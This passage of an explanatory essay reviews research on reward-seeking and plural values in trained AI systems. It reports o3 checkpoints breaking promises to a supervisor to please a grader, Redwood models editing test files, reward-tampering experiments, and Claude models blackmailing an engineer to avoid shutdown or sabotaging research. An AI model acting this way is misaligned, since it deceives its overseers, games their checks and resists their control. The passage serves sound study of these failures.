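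*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, tries to say when the general motive wins. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The average reward is then

$$\bar R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

- *p* is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking reasoning.
- *s* is the average reward of those attempts, called the *reward-seeking skill*.
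- ℓ is the average reward of the other attempts, called the *local skill*, because it may consist of tricks that work only in one environment (a type of task with its own way of earning reward).

Training changes all three. If *p*, *s* and ℓ are logistic functions of the adjustable parameters *z*, *x* and *y*, following the gradient of the average reward gives a simple set of equations with the properties that the essay describes:

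$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(s-\ell), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_s\, p\, s(1-s), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \lambda_\ell\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

The first equation applies the earlier formula for the average change in a logit to ways of reasoning instead of actions. Reward-seeking reasoning becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the alternative. In the other two equations, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. The constants λ, which the essay calls *learnabilities*, set how readily each skill improves.

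Both skills can rise to 1, so the model could eventually earn full reward with or without thinking about reward. The outcome depends on which approach becomes good and common first. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out better and the local skill is slow to catch up, or if the two start equal and reward-seeking improves faster. But if reward-seeking is rare at the start, the factor *p* in the first equation makes it spread very slowly, which gives the local skill time to catch up.

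More environments can speed this up through *transfer*. If the model starts reasoning about the grader more often in one environment, it may do so in others. For example, suppose reward-seeking reasoning appears in 1 attempt in 1,000, and its advantage averages 0.2 over the 100 updates it takes the local skill to catch up. While *p* is small, the first equation lowers 1/*p* by the size of the advantage at each update. 1/*p* falls by 20, from 1,000 to 980, so reward-seeking remains about as rare as before. With 50 environments and complete transfer, each update has 50 times the effect, so 1/*p* falls by about 1,000 and reward-seeking takes over.

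*Physics of RL* reports that the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at first, the more varied training must be for it to take hold. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the number of environments needed against the reasoning's initial frequency is close to a straight line. Reasoning that started at 1 attempt in 10,000 would have needed roughly 500 environments. Enough variety can therefore overcome initial rarity, which decided the outcome in Geodesic's example of a model reasoning about its task or its grader.

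This result depends equally on how well reward-seeking and the local skill transfer between environments. If only a tenth of each change in reward-seeking carries over, the example needs about 490 environments instead of 50, and if none carries over, variety makes no difference. If the local skill carried over completely, as reward-seeking does in the example, it would catch up 50 times sooner, and reward-seeking would do no better with 50 environments than with one. The essay's main scaling result assumes that reward-seeking reasoning transfers well and local skills hardly transfer at all. The essay also simulates environments that differ in how similar they are and in how the model starts out. Reward-seeking again increased with variety, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

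Real tasks may not meet these conditions. A model that learns to find bugs in one program gets better at finding them in others, without thinking about graders. One commenter noted that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Nothing in the equations is specific to reward. If *p* were the probability of reading the instructions carefully, the same calculation would predict that varied training makes careful reading dominant. The equations support the claim that variety favours general strategies, but we need a separate argument to show that thinking about reward earns more reward than other general strategies do.

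The essay also counts reasoning about reward as reward-seeking whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model could think about its grader in every task because it wants to help its users and treats the grader's criteria as a guide to what the users need. Reward-seeking reasoning would then have prevailed over other kinds of reasoning without reward becoming an ultimate motive.

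*Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about reward. According to the essay, dropping this assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win, since a reward-seeker could then draw on local skills. A commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If reward-seeking mostly borrows from local skill, the commenter argued, training may improve that skill without adding the extra reasoning, which has a disadvantage that the equations leave out.

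Nobody has measured these quantities in a large training run, and the essay predicts that doing so would be hopelessly difficult. It proposes small experiments in which researchers give a language model a known advantage from thinking about reward, make such thinking common enough at the start, and vary the number of environments. If the theory is right, the model should need less of this thinking at the start as the number of environments grows.

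### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In a study published in July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how reward-seeking changes during a real training run. A model whose goal is to satisfy users behaves the same as one whose goal is to satisfy its grader whenever the grader rewards what users want. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believes the grader rewards and checked whether its behaviour followed.

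Putting the new belief in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models often recognise it as a test. One model decided to side with users on the grounds that graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues instead trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides. In the documents for one copy of the model, OpenAI's grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and OpenAI's leadership favours ordinary loops. The documents for another copy reversed these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

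Setting two parties against each other keeps a model from assuming that they want the same thing, as one did in early trials. The researchers had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law requiring list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law and began to write comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it. It has less reason to do so if it believes that users want the opposite.

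The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often a feature appears, on a log-odds scale:

$$\text{shift} = \log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \log\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}$$

Here *q*₁ is how often the feature appears in code from the copy that believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. *q*₂ is how often it appears in code from the copy with the opposite beliefs. The log-odds scale keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. A positive value means the model sides with the grader.

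To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the party each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The original model already leaned that way, and the training to please users had been less effective than the other two kinds.

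The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved snapshots) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested them on three matters of coding style and averaged the results over 14 evaluations. Between the earliest and latest checkpoints, the grader gained influence relative to users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. The balance between the other parties changed much less, so the later model wasn't simply more inclined to obey anyone the documents mentioned.

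The grader's influence relative to users clearly increased on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four original evaluations. On one of those two, which combined programming with ethical dilemmas, the grader's relative influence more likely fell than rose.

A further test concerned honesty. The model needs administrator rights to finish a programming task, and to get them it must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool. It can't finish the task without that tool. In one set of documents the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other set these preferences are swapped. The checkpoints broke their promise at these rates:

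| | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grows from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second evaluation, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, shows the same pattern.

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make the model more dishonest. By contrast, believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they all discussed honesty at length.

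These results count against the simple account that the late checkpoint's only goal is for its code to pass the tests. A model with that goal would keep breaking its promise whatever the grader's preference about honesty, because it has no other way to finish the task. It would also have no reason to change its quotation marks, another style choice in the study. The late checkpoint's behaviour follows the grader's preferences even when they have nothing to do with passing tests.

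Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, both of which had learned to earn reward by editing the test files. On one style choice, whether to use comprehensions or loops in short Python problems, the trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so training that rewarded one kind of cheating seems to have produced a broader tendency to follow graders' preferences.

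That fits the example of the shared weight, although the training wasn't especially varied. But the same kind of training had a much smaller effect on the other model, Kimi K2.5, where the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that Kimi absorbed its training less thoroughly. Documents about OpenAI's grader may also be less relevant to a model from another company.

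### What else could explain the shift

A late checkpoint might follow the grader more only because it recalls the documents better, and it did mention them more often in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the answers in which a model recalled the preferences correctly, and the grader's influence still grew. However, this check used very little data from the early checkpoint, keeping at most 1.1% of its answers on each of the ten evaluations added to the original four. The increase also appeared among answers of similar length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

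Perhaps the late checkpoint believed some documents more than others. After extensive training on code, a model may readily believe that a grader checks quotation marks but find it hard to believe that OpenAI's leadership has a policy on them. It would then side with the grader because it had learned only the grader's preference. When the researchers asked the checkpoints how realistic the documents were, the late one gave slightly lower ratings for every party, which is some evidence against this explanation. But as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, a model's stated opinion of a document may not match how much it learned from it.

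Programming style might also be more closely associated with graders than with users or executives. A good test would set the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with code, but the researchers haven't run this test.

Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that when a model loses reward for refusing to hardcode an answer, training might change its belief about what the developers want but leave its wish to please them intact. The model would then hardcode answers because it sincerely believed the developers wanted this. The documents in the honesty test should rule this out, because they show the leadership explicitly demanding honesty. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that demand, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and broke its promise anyway. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, though, so it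 doesn't show how often the model reasons like this.

All of the o3 evidence comes from one training run. Højmark and colleagues also cite related findings about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. As that model trained, it did more unverbalized reasoning about graders, and suppressing its internal representation of the grader lowered the reward it earned. The behaviours that changed mostly concerned style and presentation.

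The evidence makes it likely that reinforcement learning increased the o3 checkpoints' tendency to do what they believed a grader wanted. It does not show whether the variety of the training was responsible, because the late checkpoint had simply had more training than the early one. An experiment to test variety would train copies of one model for the same number of updates, some on ten kinds of task and others on a thousand.

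The study also doesn't show that pleasing the grader is an ultimate motive, because Højmark and colleagues' count includes models that please the grader only as a means to some other goal.

It also does not show that one motive has replaced the others. All 14 evaluations involve writing code, where the researchers expected reward-seeking to be strongest, so the late checkpoint might try to satisfy graders only when it programs. Repeating the procedure on letters of condolence would help settle this. If the letters followed the grader's supposed preferences as closely as the code does, that would be much better evidence of a single general motive.

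Even in evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints chose an action aimed at the grader in only 39–42% of transcripts. Other motives could explain many of the remaining transcripts, but the transcripts don't prove this, because a reward-seeker can also misjudge what its grader wants.

### Tampering with the reward

A model that changes its quotation marks to suit a grader still earns its reward by handing in work, and it might never tamper with the reward itself. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, tested for tampering by training versions of Claude on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward, then giving the models a chance to rewrite their own reward function. They very rarely did so. In a 2025 essay on reward hacking, Alex Turner counts 8 cases in 33,000 trials and takes this as support for the thesis that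 trained systems won't mainly pursue the reward signal.

The result counts against a strong and general desire for a higher reward figure, at least in those models. But they were much less capable than the models of 2026, and a model may leave its reward function alone because it hasn't considered changing it or expects to be caught. The experiment and the o3 study also test different things, since a model could pass up every opportunity to tamper and still tailor all its work to the grader.

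Turner has made two public predictions about this, and expects both of the results they describe to fail to appear. The first concerns a published result that meets three conditions:

- A system trained by reinforcement learning chooses a higher reward without completing the task over completing the task without a higher reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard training, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of doing so.
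- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

The first condition closely follows the definition of a reward optimizer in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The second prediction requires all of this and evidence that the model wasn't just acting out stereotypes about AI. For example, the behaviour could appear in a model that had never read about AI, or persist after researchers reliably removed the stereotypes.

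The o3 study comes closest to meeting the condition about standard training, since the checkpoints came from an ordinary capabilities run and the documents contained no examples of a model pursuing reward. It doesn't meet the first condition, because its tests don't force a choice between completing the task and satisfying the grader. When the late checkpoint broke its promise, it gave up honesty but still did both. In the style tests, code with either kind of quotation mark completes the task.

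Another of the study's evaluations tests more directly whether reward itself is the goal. A user asks for an odd number, but text attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. In one transcript, a late checkpoint answered 4, giving up the task for the reward. But this was a selected example from a single kind of task, and the rate of grader-directed actions across the targeted evaluations was 39–42%, well short of 70%.

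The checkpoints also don't meet the third condition, because in these experiments they changed their answers without interfering with how the reward was assigned. Redwood's models did edit test files. This is harder to classify, because the tests determine the reward, much like the timer that another model overwrote. But the models learned to do this on programming tasks where it was rewarded, so it doesn't show a preference for reward across diverse tasks. The 2026 results therefore don't fulfil Turner's first prediction or the second, which depends on the first.

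The third condition matters less to whether an agent has plural values than to Turner's thesis. An agent that sought only its grader's approval in every task would have a single ultimate motive, but it could still fail Turner's test by never trying to change how the grader worked.

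## What trained networks show about single and multiple values

Language models like o3 train on text about goals, rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it is hard to say which of their motives came from reward. Game-playing networks that start from random weights have no such pretraining, and each learns from a single scalar reward. They are therefore the clearest test of whether one reward signal can produce several values.

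### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

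This looks like one mistaken goal. The agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, which is weak evidence of a second goal. But a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found a small edge of 3.63% for its own standard agent and suggests that the agent may just have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, since an agent that survives longer also bumps into more coins.

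The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates the return. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was in view. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. One reward had therefore taught the critic to track the wall and the actor to move right. These are not two motives, because the critic never moves the character and its output is a "value" only in the sense of expected return.

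The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't settle how many goals an agent has either. Langosco and colleagues ask whether a path τ through the game is better explained by an agent pursuing some reward function or by a fixed rule linking observations to moves. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where η(*R*) is the prior probability of the reward function *R*. The sum expresses uncertainty about which single function the agent pursues. An agent with two goals fits only if somebody has included a function that combines them.

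Another of their experiments is a better candidate for an example of plural values. An agent in a maze collected keys, each of which could open one chest, and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. With ten keys and five chests, for example, it needed only five keys, but it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

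This resembles the test in which the office robot gets a battery that never runs down. The agent kept going after keys when they were no longer useful, so it may have come to value them for their own sake. Or it may never have learned when to stop, because it had never had keys to spare. Either way, a reward for chests alone produced an agent that was drawn to keys it didn't need and, less strongly, to chests.

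Whether agents learn mistaken goals like these depends on how often training separates those goals from the rewarded one. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

In theory, such levels can be too rare to help. Suppose a coin gives a reward of 1 and lies away from the end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right still averages at least 0.999, so it would gain little by learning to seek the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward is vulnerable in this way. It recommends minimising worst-case *regret* instead, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward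 the agent gets. If the agent misses the coin on a level, its regret there is 1, however rare the level is.

### Cheese and the corner

The maze network that Alex Turner took up after shard theory comes from the same set of experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to find cheese in mazes. During the *n*th network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the *n* × *n* squares at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, mainly studied the *n* = 5 network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

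Mini and colleagues put cheese anywhere in the maze and kept about 5,000 runs in which the network came to a fork, with one path leading to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the corner and when it was close to the fork, measured both in steps and in a straight line. They conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals".

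A single ranking could explain much of this. Suppose the network values cheese at 10 and the corner at 4, can have only one of them, and discounts both by 5% per step. Cheese 10 steps away is then worth 6.0, cheese 30 steps away 2.1, and a corner 5 steps away 3.1. The network would go to the cheese when it is near and to the corner when the cheese is far, without any change in what it values, which is only weak plurality.

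The straight-line distance doesn't fit this ranking, because being close to cheese behind a wall doesn't make it quicker to reach. Mini and colleagues take the distance's influence as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the pull toward it, as shard theory predicts. But the evidence is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When they checked the 13 networks from *n* = 3 to *n* = 15, the distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in a fourth.

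A layer about halfway through the network has 128 grids of activations, called channels, and Mini and colleagues found 11 that seemed to mark where the cheese was. To check, they replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, though it was hard to steer the network to some places.

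They also recorded how the network's activity changed when cheese was added to a maze. Subtracting that change made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and adding a similar pattern for the corner made it more likely to go there. Doing both at once produced both effects, so the pull of the cheese and the pull of the corner seem to be at least partly separate inside the network.

This is stronger evidence than behaviour alone that more than one thing steers the network, but it doesn't show strong plurality. Subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have changed what the network perceived rather than how much it valued cheese. A network with one fixed ranking would also ignore cheese it couldn't see.

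The comparison between networks may matter more. Those with *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right region. As the region grew, networks became better at finding cheese anywhere, although location kept some influence until the region was quite large. So networks pursued both cheese and the corner when training had partly separated the two. With little separation they had a single mistaken goal, the corner, and with a lot they came closer to having only the intended goal, the cheese.

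That counts against the claim that further training doesn't merge values, at least when one value is an imperfect correlate of the reward for the other. It is weaker evidence about a robot that needs both cans and a charged battery, because more varied training would still reward both.

### Values left over from earlier training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment of this kind. Agents learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and each move that didn't reach it gave a penalty of 0.1. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of these on a second object to produce 96 more. They then tested every agent in new mazes containing two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it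 reached first.

Agents trained on one object and then another still favoured features of the first, even features that the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which the agent's preferences depend on a few numbers, one for each colour and shape. In a simplified version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training on an object changes these numbers by

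$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{V - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

- *w* lists how much the agent values each feature.
- φ has a 1 for each feature of the rewarded object and a 0 for every other feature.
- φ · *w* is how much the agent currently values the object, the sum over its features.
- *V* is the value at which training on the object stops having an effect.

Suppose *V* is 4 and all the numbers start at 0. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black diamond, black and diamond also rise to 2, and nothing lowers red or cross, so the agent ends up valuing four features. If it trains on a black cross instead, the object is already worth 2 because the agent values crosses. The remaining 2 is split equally between the two features, raising cross to 3 and black to only 1.

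This is a clear case of old values surviving later training in agents that were not trained on human text. Later training removes a value only if acting on it reduces reward, and the old values reduced these agents' reward very little because the rewarded object was the only one in their training mazes. But a version of the model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well as the full one, so the order mattered less than one might expect.

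Brown and Young also gave each object a single score per agent, like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of held-out pairs. So these agents seem to have several values and something close to one ranking, which is weak plurality.

However, the experiment could easily have missed strong plurality. The result for each pair is an average over 100 mazes, and which object was nearer varied between mazes. Averaging hides any effect of the particular maze, which is the kind of effect Mini and colleagues were looking for. A monist could also say that an agent trained on one red cross has a single motive, to approach whatever looks most like a red cross. That explanation is less convincing for an agent that goes after both crosses and black diamonds.

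### Good behaviour in chat, blackmail with tools

Language models sometimes behave well in one setting and badly in another, as one would expect if their values were tied to contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates a case at Anthropic. The company had used almost only chats without tools to train its Claude 4 models to be harmless. The models behaved well in chat, but when testers gave them tools, a goal and a fictional ethical dilemma, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

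A shard theorist could say that training had strengthened harmlessness in chats, but that this value wasn't active in other settings. In a related explanation, Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on what it learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The stakes were the same, so the change of context seems to have altered the model's priorities. Alternatively, the model might have one steady aim, to continue a story plausibly, and predict different conduct for different characters.

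To find a remedy, the researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice worked about as well as the best of these datasets and used one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in those conversations takes no action.

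Training can change a model's behavior narrowly or broadly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, so the change was tied to the context of training. The advice conversations had a broad effect, so what a model learns in one context can carry over to a very different one. How far it carries over seems to depend on whether the training teaches reasons or only actions.

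Anthropic's experience since then has been mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update summarizes one team's observations and gives no figures for how often this happens or how large the effects are. Lindsey also notes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes transcripts a poorer guide to why a model behaved differently in two settings.

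Most of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* trained the model to imitate written examples and didn't use a reward. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects, but the figures above are better evidence about training in general than about training on a scalar.

### One ranking of 500 outcomes

By contrast, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found evidence that larger models rank outcomes more consistently. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer, and presented each pair in both orders.

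They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the answers. In their model, the utility of an event isn't a fixed number but varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. If a language model's answers ran in circles, no set of utilities would fit them well.

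The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would give 25%, since 2 of the 8 possible patterns for three pairs are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, and the researchers could increasingly read an event's utility from the model's internal activity.

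They also asked open questions, such as which of a museum's paintings the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking has some influence outside the A-or-B format, but it doesn't predict many of the answers.

A model can value parrots, property rights and human lives and still rank all the combinations consistently, so these results are compatible with weak plurality. They are some evidence against strong plurality. If merely mentioning a parrot activated one value and mentioning a law activated another, the model's priorities would shift from one pair of options to the next, and we would expect more circular preferences.

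But nearly all the questions put the model in the same situation, answering a survey. A model could rank passing tests above honesty when it writes code and do the reverse when it chats. Its survey answers could still be perfectly consistent, and so could its choices within each kind of work. Detecting the difference would require estimating its utilities separately in each setting and comparing them.

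The method can also make preferences look more stable than they are. If a model always picks whichever event comes first, it chooses each event half the time, because each pair appears in both orders. The analysis then records indifference, which hides a strong order effect before anyone checks for consistency. Mazeika and colleagues find that larger models answer more decisively when the order changes, so this can't explain the whole trend. But a good fit describes a model's average answers, and any one answer may depend on how the question was phrased.

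In their own results, GPT-4o's choices between pairs of options imply that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, yet the same model may deny valuing people differently by country when asked outright. The ranking could be its real value and the denial a polite habit, or both could be values that different questions activate. The survey alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

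### Plural values and plain inconsistency

A model that gives different answers on different days might have no stable values. Under strong plurality, by contrast, a value tied to a context should affect the model's answers in the same way each time that context recurs.

Suppose a model keeps a promise in 90% of chats and 30% of coding tasks with equal stakes. If rewording the prompts changes each rate by only a few points, the setting probably explains the difference. If rewording alone can lower the rate in chats from 90% to 30%, the model is just unstable. Few studies report variation across both settings and wordings, so it is often unclear which one explains their results.

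Predictable behavior isn't enough to show a motive. A model that always picks the first option is completely predictable, but it isn't steering toward any outcome. The maze network gives better evidence of a motive, because it often changed its route to reach the cheese when the researchers moved it. But its choices between cheese and corner were only partly predictable. Using the three distances reduced wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%, and the remaining errors could come from noise or some feature of the mazes that nobody measured.

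### Human text and many graders

Even if a language model clearly had several context-bound values, scalar reward might not have produced them. Human writing is full of people with many motives, and a model that learns to predict that writing learns to imitate those people. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, even across model families, and suspect that the cause is overlap in the models' training text.

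*Teaching Claude Why* provides more direct evidence. Kutasov and colleagues trained some copies of a small Claude model on extra documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, then trained all the copies with the same kind of reinforcement learning. The copies trained on the documents behaved better before the reinforcement learning and still behaved better after it, so differences that come from text can survive training on reward.

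The other complication is that a language model's single reward often combines several graders, such as tests for code and a reward model for chats. A model that ends up caring about both passing tests and pleasing users was trained by developers who had already chosen to reward both. The office robot has the same problem, because its reward depends on both collecting cans and avoiding a flat battery.

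The robot can also illustrate an experiment that would separate these causes. One version gets a reward only for cans, so that charging pays off only by letting it collect more of them. Another gets a separate reward for charging. Half the robots of each version start from random weights, and the other half start from a network that has learned from human text. All of them train in the same rooms for the same number of updates. The experimenter then fits batteries that never run down and sees which robots still visit the charger. If they do, the possible explanations are:

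| | Reward for cans only | Separate rewards for cans and charging |
|---|---|---|
| **No human text** | Scalar training made charging an end in itself | The extra reward may have done so |
| **Human text first** | The text may have supplied the motive | The text or the extra reward may be responsible |

To test for strong plurality as well, the experimenter would offer every robot the same trade between cans and charge in several rooms.

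Nobody appears to have run the whole comparison. The agent that hoarded keys belongs in the top-left cell, since it was trained without text and rewarded only for opening chests. The maze network belongs there too. Both suggest that one reward from one source can leave an agent with more than one pull, though neither study included the other three cells. Brown and Young trained far more agents without text, 298 in all, but the agents trained in two stages were rewarded for a different object in each stage, and no test offered the same choice in clearly different contexts.

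Researchers probably can't test the top row with language models, because a model trained on no text can't attempt the tasks. They could instead train one copy of a model on stories about characters with a single overriding aim and another on stories about characters with many aims, then give both copies the same reward. If the copies ended up with equally many values, reward would be the more likely source. If they still differed in the way the stories did, much of the plurality in today's models may have come from their training text.

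## Whether several values survive conflict and reflection

Reflection, like training, could merge an agent's values. A capable agent can notice that its values conflict, work out what it loses as a result, and change how it makes decisions. According to the argument for plural values, several values would survive this kind of reflection too.

### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent manages a donation of $1,000, which a bank will pay out at a random moment in the coming year. The money can go to medical research or to an animal shelter. The agent can change its choice whenever it likes, but each change takes $1 out of the donation. It prefers research when at work and the shelter when at home, so it pays $1 every morning to switch to research and $1 every evening to switch back. Each day it ends with the choice it started with, and the donation is $2 smaller. Over 250 working days, the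 fees add up to $500.

Decision theorists call this a *money pump*. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes the victim as someone who pays a fee and ends up facing a decision they had already faced. The delay before the payout matters because neither charity receives anything until then, so the agent gets nothing for its fees. A person who pays to swap shoes for slippers each evening, by contrast, gets comfortable feet for the money.

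Suppose the payout comes halfway through the year on average, and the agent is equally likely to be at work or at home when it does. By then the agent will have lost $250 to fees, so each charity can expect $375. If the agent split the donation in January and left it alone, each charity would get $500. Tossing a coin once and giving everything to the winner would also give each charity $500 on average. Both plans beat switching, whether the agent judges them at work or at home.

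The agent therefore has a reason to settle on one plan, but no reason to stop caring about research or the shelter. It must, however, stick to the plan even when it would rather not. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*, a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* describes its psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem.

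### The weighted sum behind an agreement

Values agree on a policy only in the sense that the agent adopts one that does reasonably well by each of them. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would do better by one value without doing worse by another. Splitting the donation is Pareto optimal, unlike switching back and forth.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a result about such policies. The paper is about two people or countries that build one machine to serve them both, but the mathematics applies equally to two values in one agent. Every Pareto optimal policy π* maximises a weighted sum:

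$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[U_i \mid \pi]$$

Here *U*ᵢ is the utility function of value *i*, and the weights *w*ᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1.

The proof assumes that the agent can pick between policies at random before it starts. If one policy scores 10 and 0 on two values and another scores 0 and 10, choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average of 5 on each. On a graph of every policy's scores, with one value on each axis, mixing fills in the straight line between any two points. The resulting shape is *convex*, which means it has no dents. Every point on its upper edge lies on a straight line that has the whole shape on or below it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

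The result can fail if mixing isn't allowed. The balanced driving style scored 4 for both speed and safety, and neither of its rivals beat it on both, yet no weighting of speed and safety made it the top choice. If mixing is allowed, a coin toss between the rivals averages 5 on each score, so the balanced style is no longer Pareto optimal.

A passenger could object that the coin will produce either a dangerous trip or a very slow one, and that neither is better than the balanced trip in both speed and safety. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) develops this kind of objection with an axiom called Negative Dominance, which allows a preference for one lottery over another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that, when enough options are unranked, this axiom conflicts with Independence, a standard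 axiom of expected utility theory. It recommends exploring theories that keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. An agent that followed such a theory could reject the coin and keep the balanced style, and the weighted-sum result would not apply to it.

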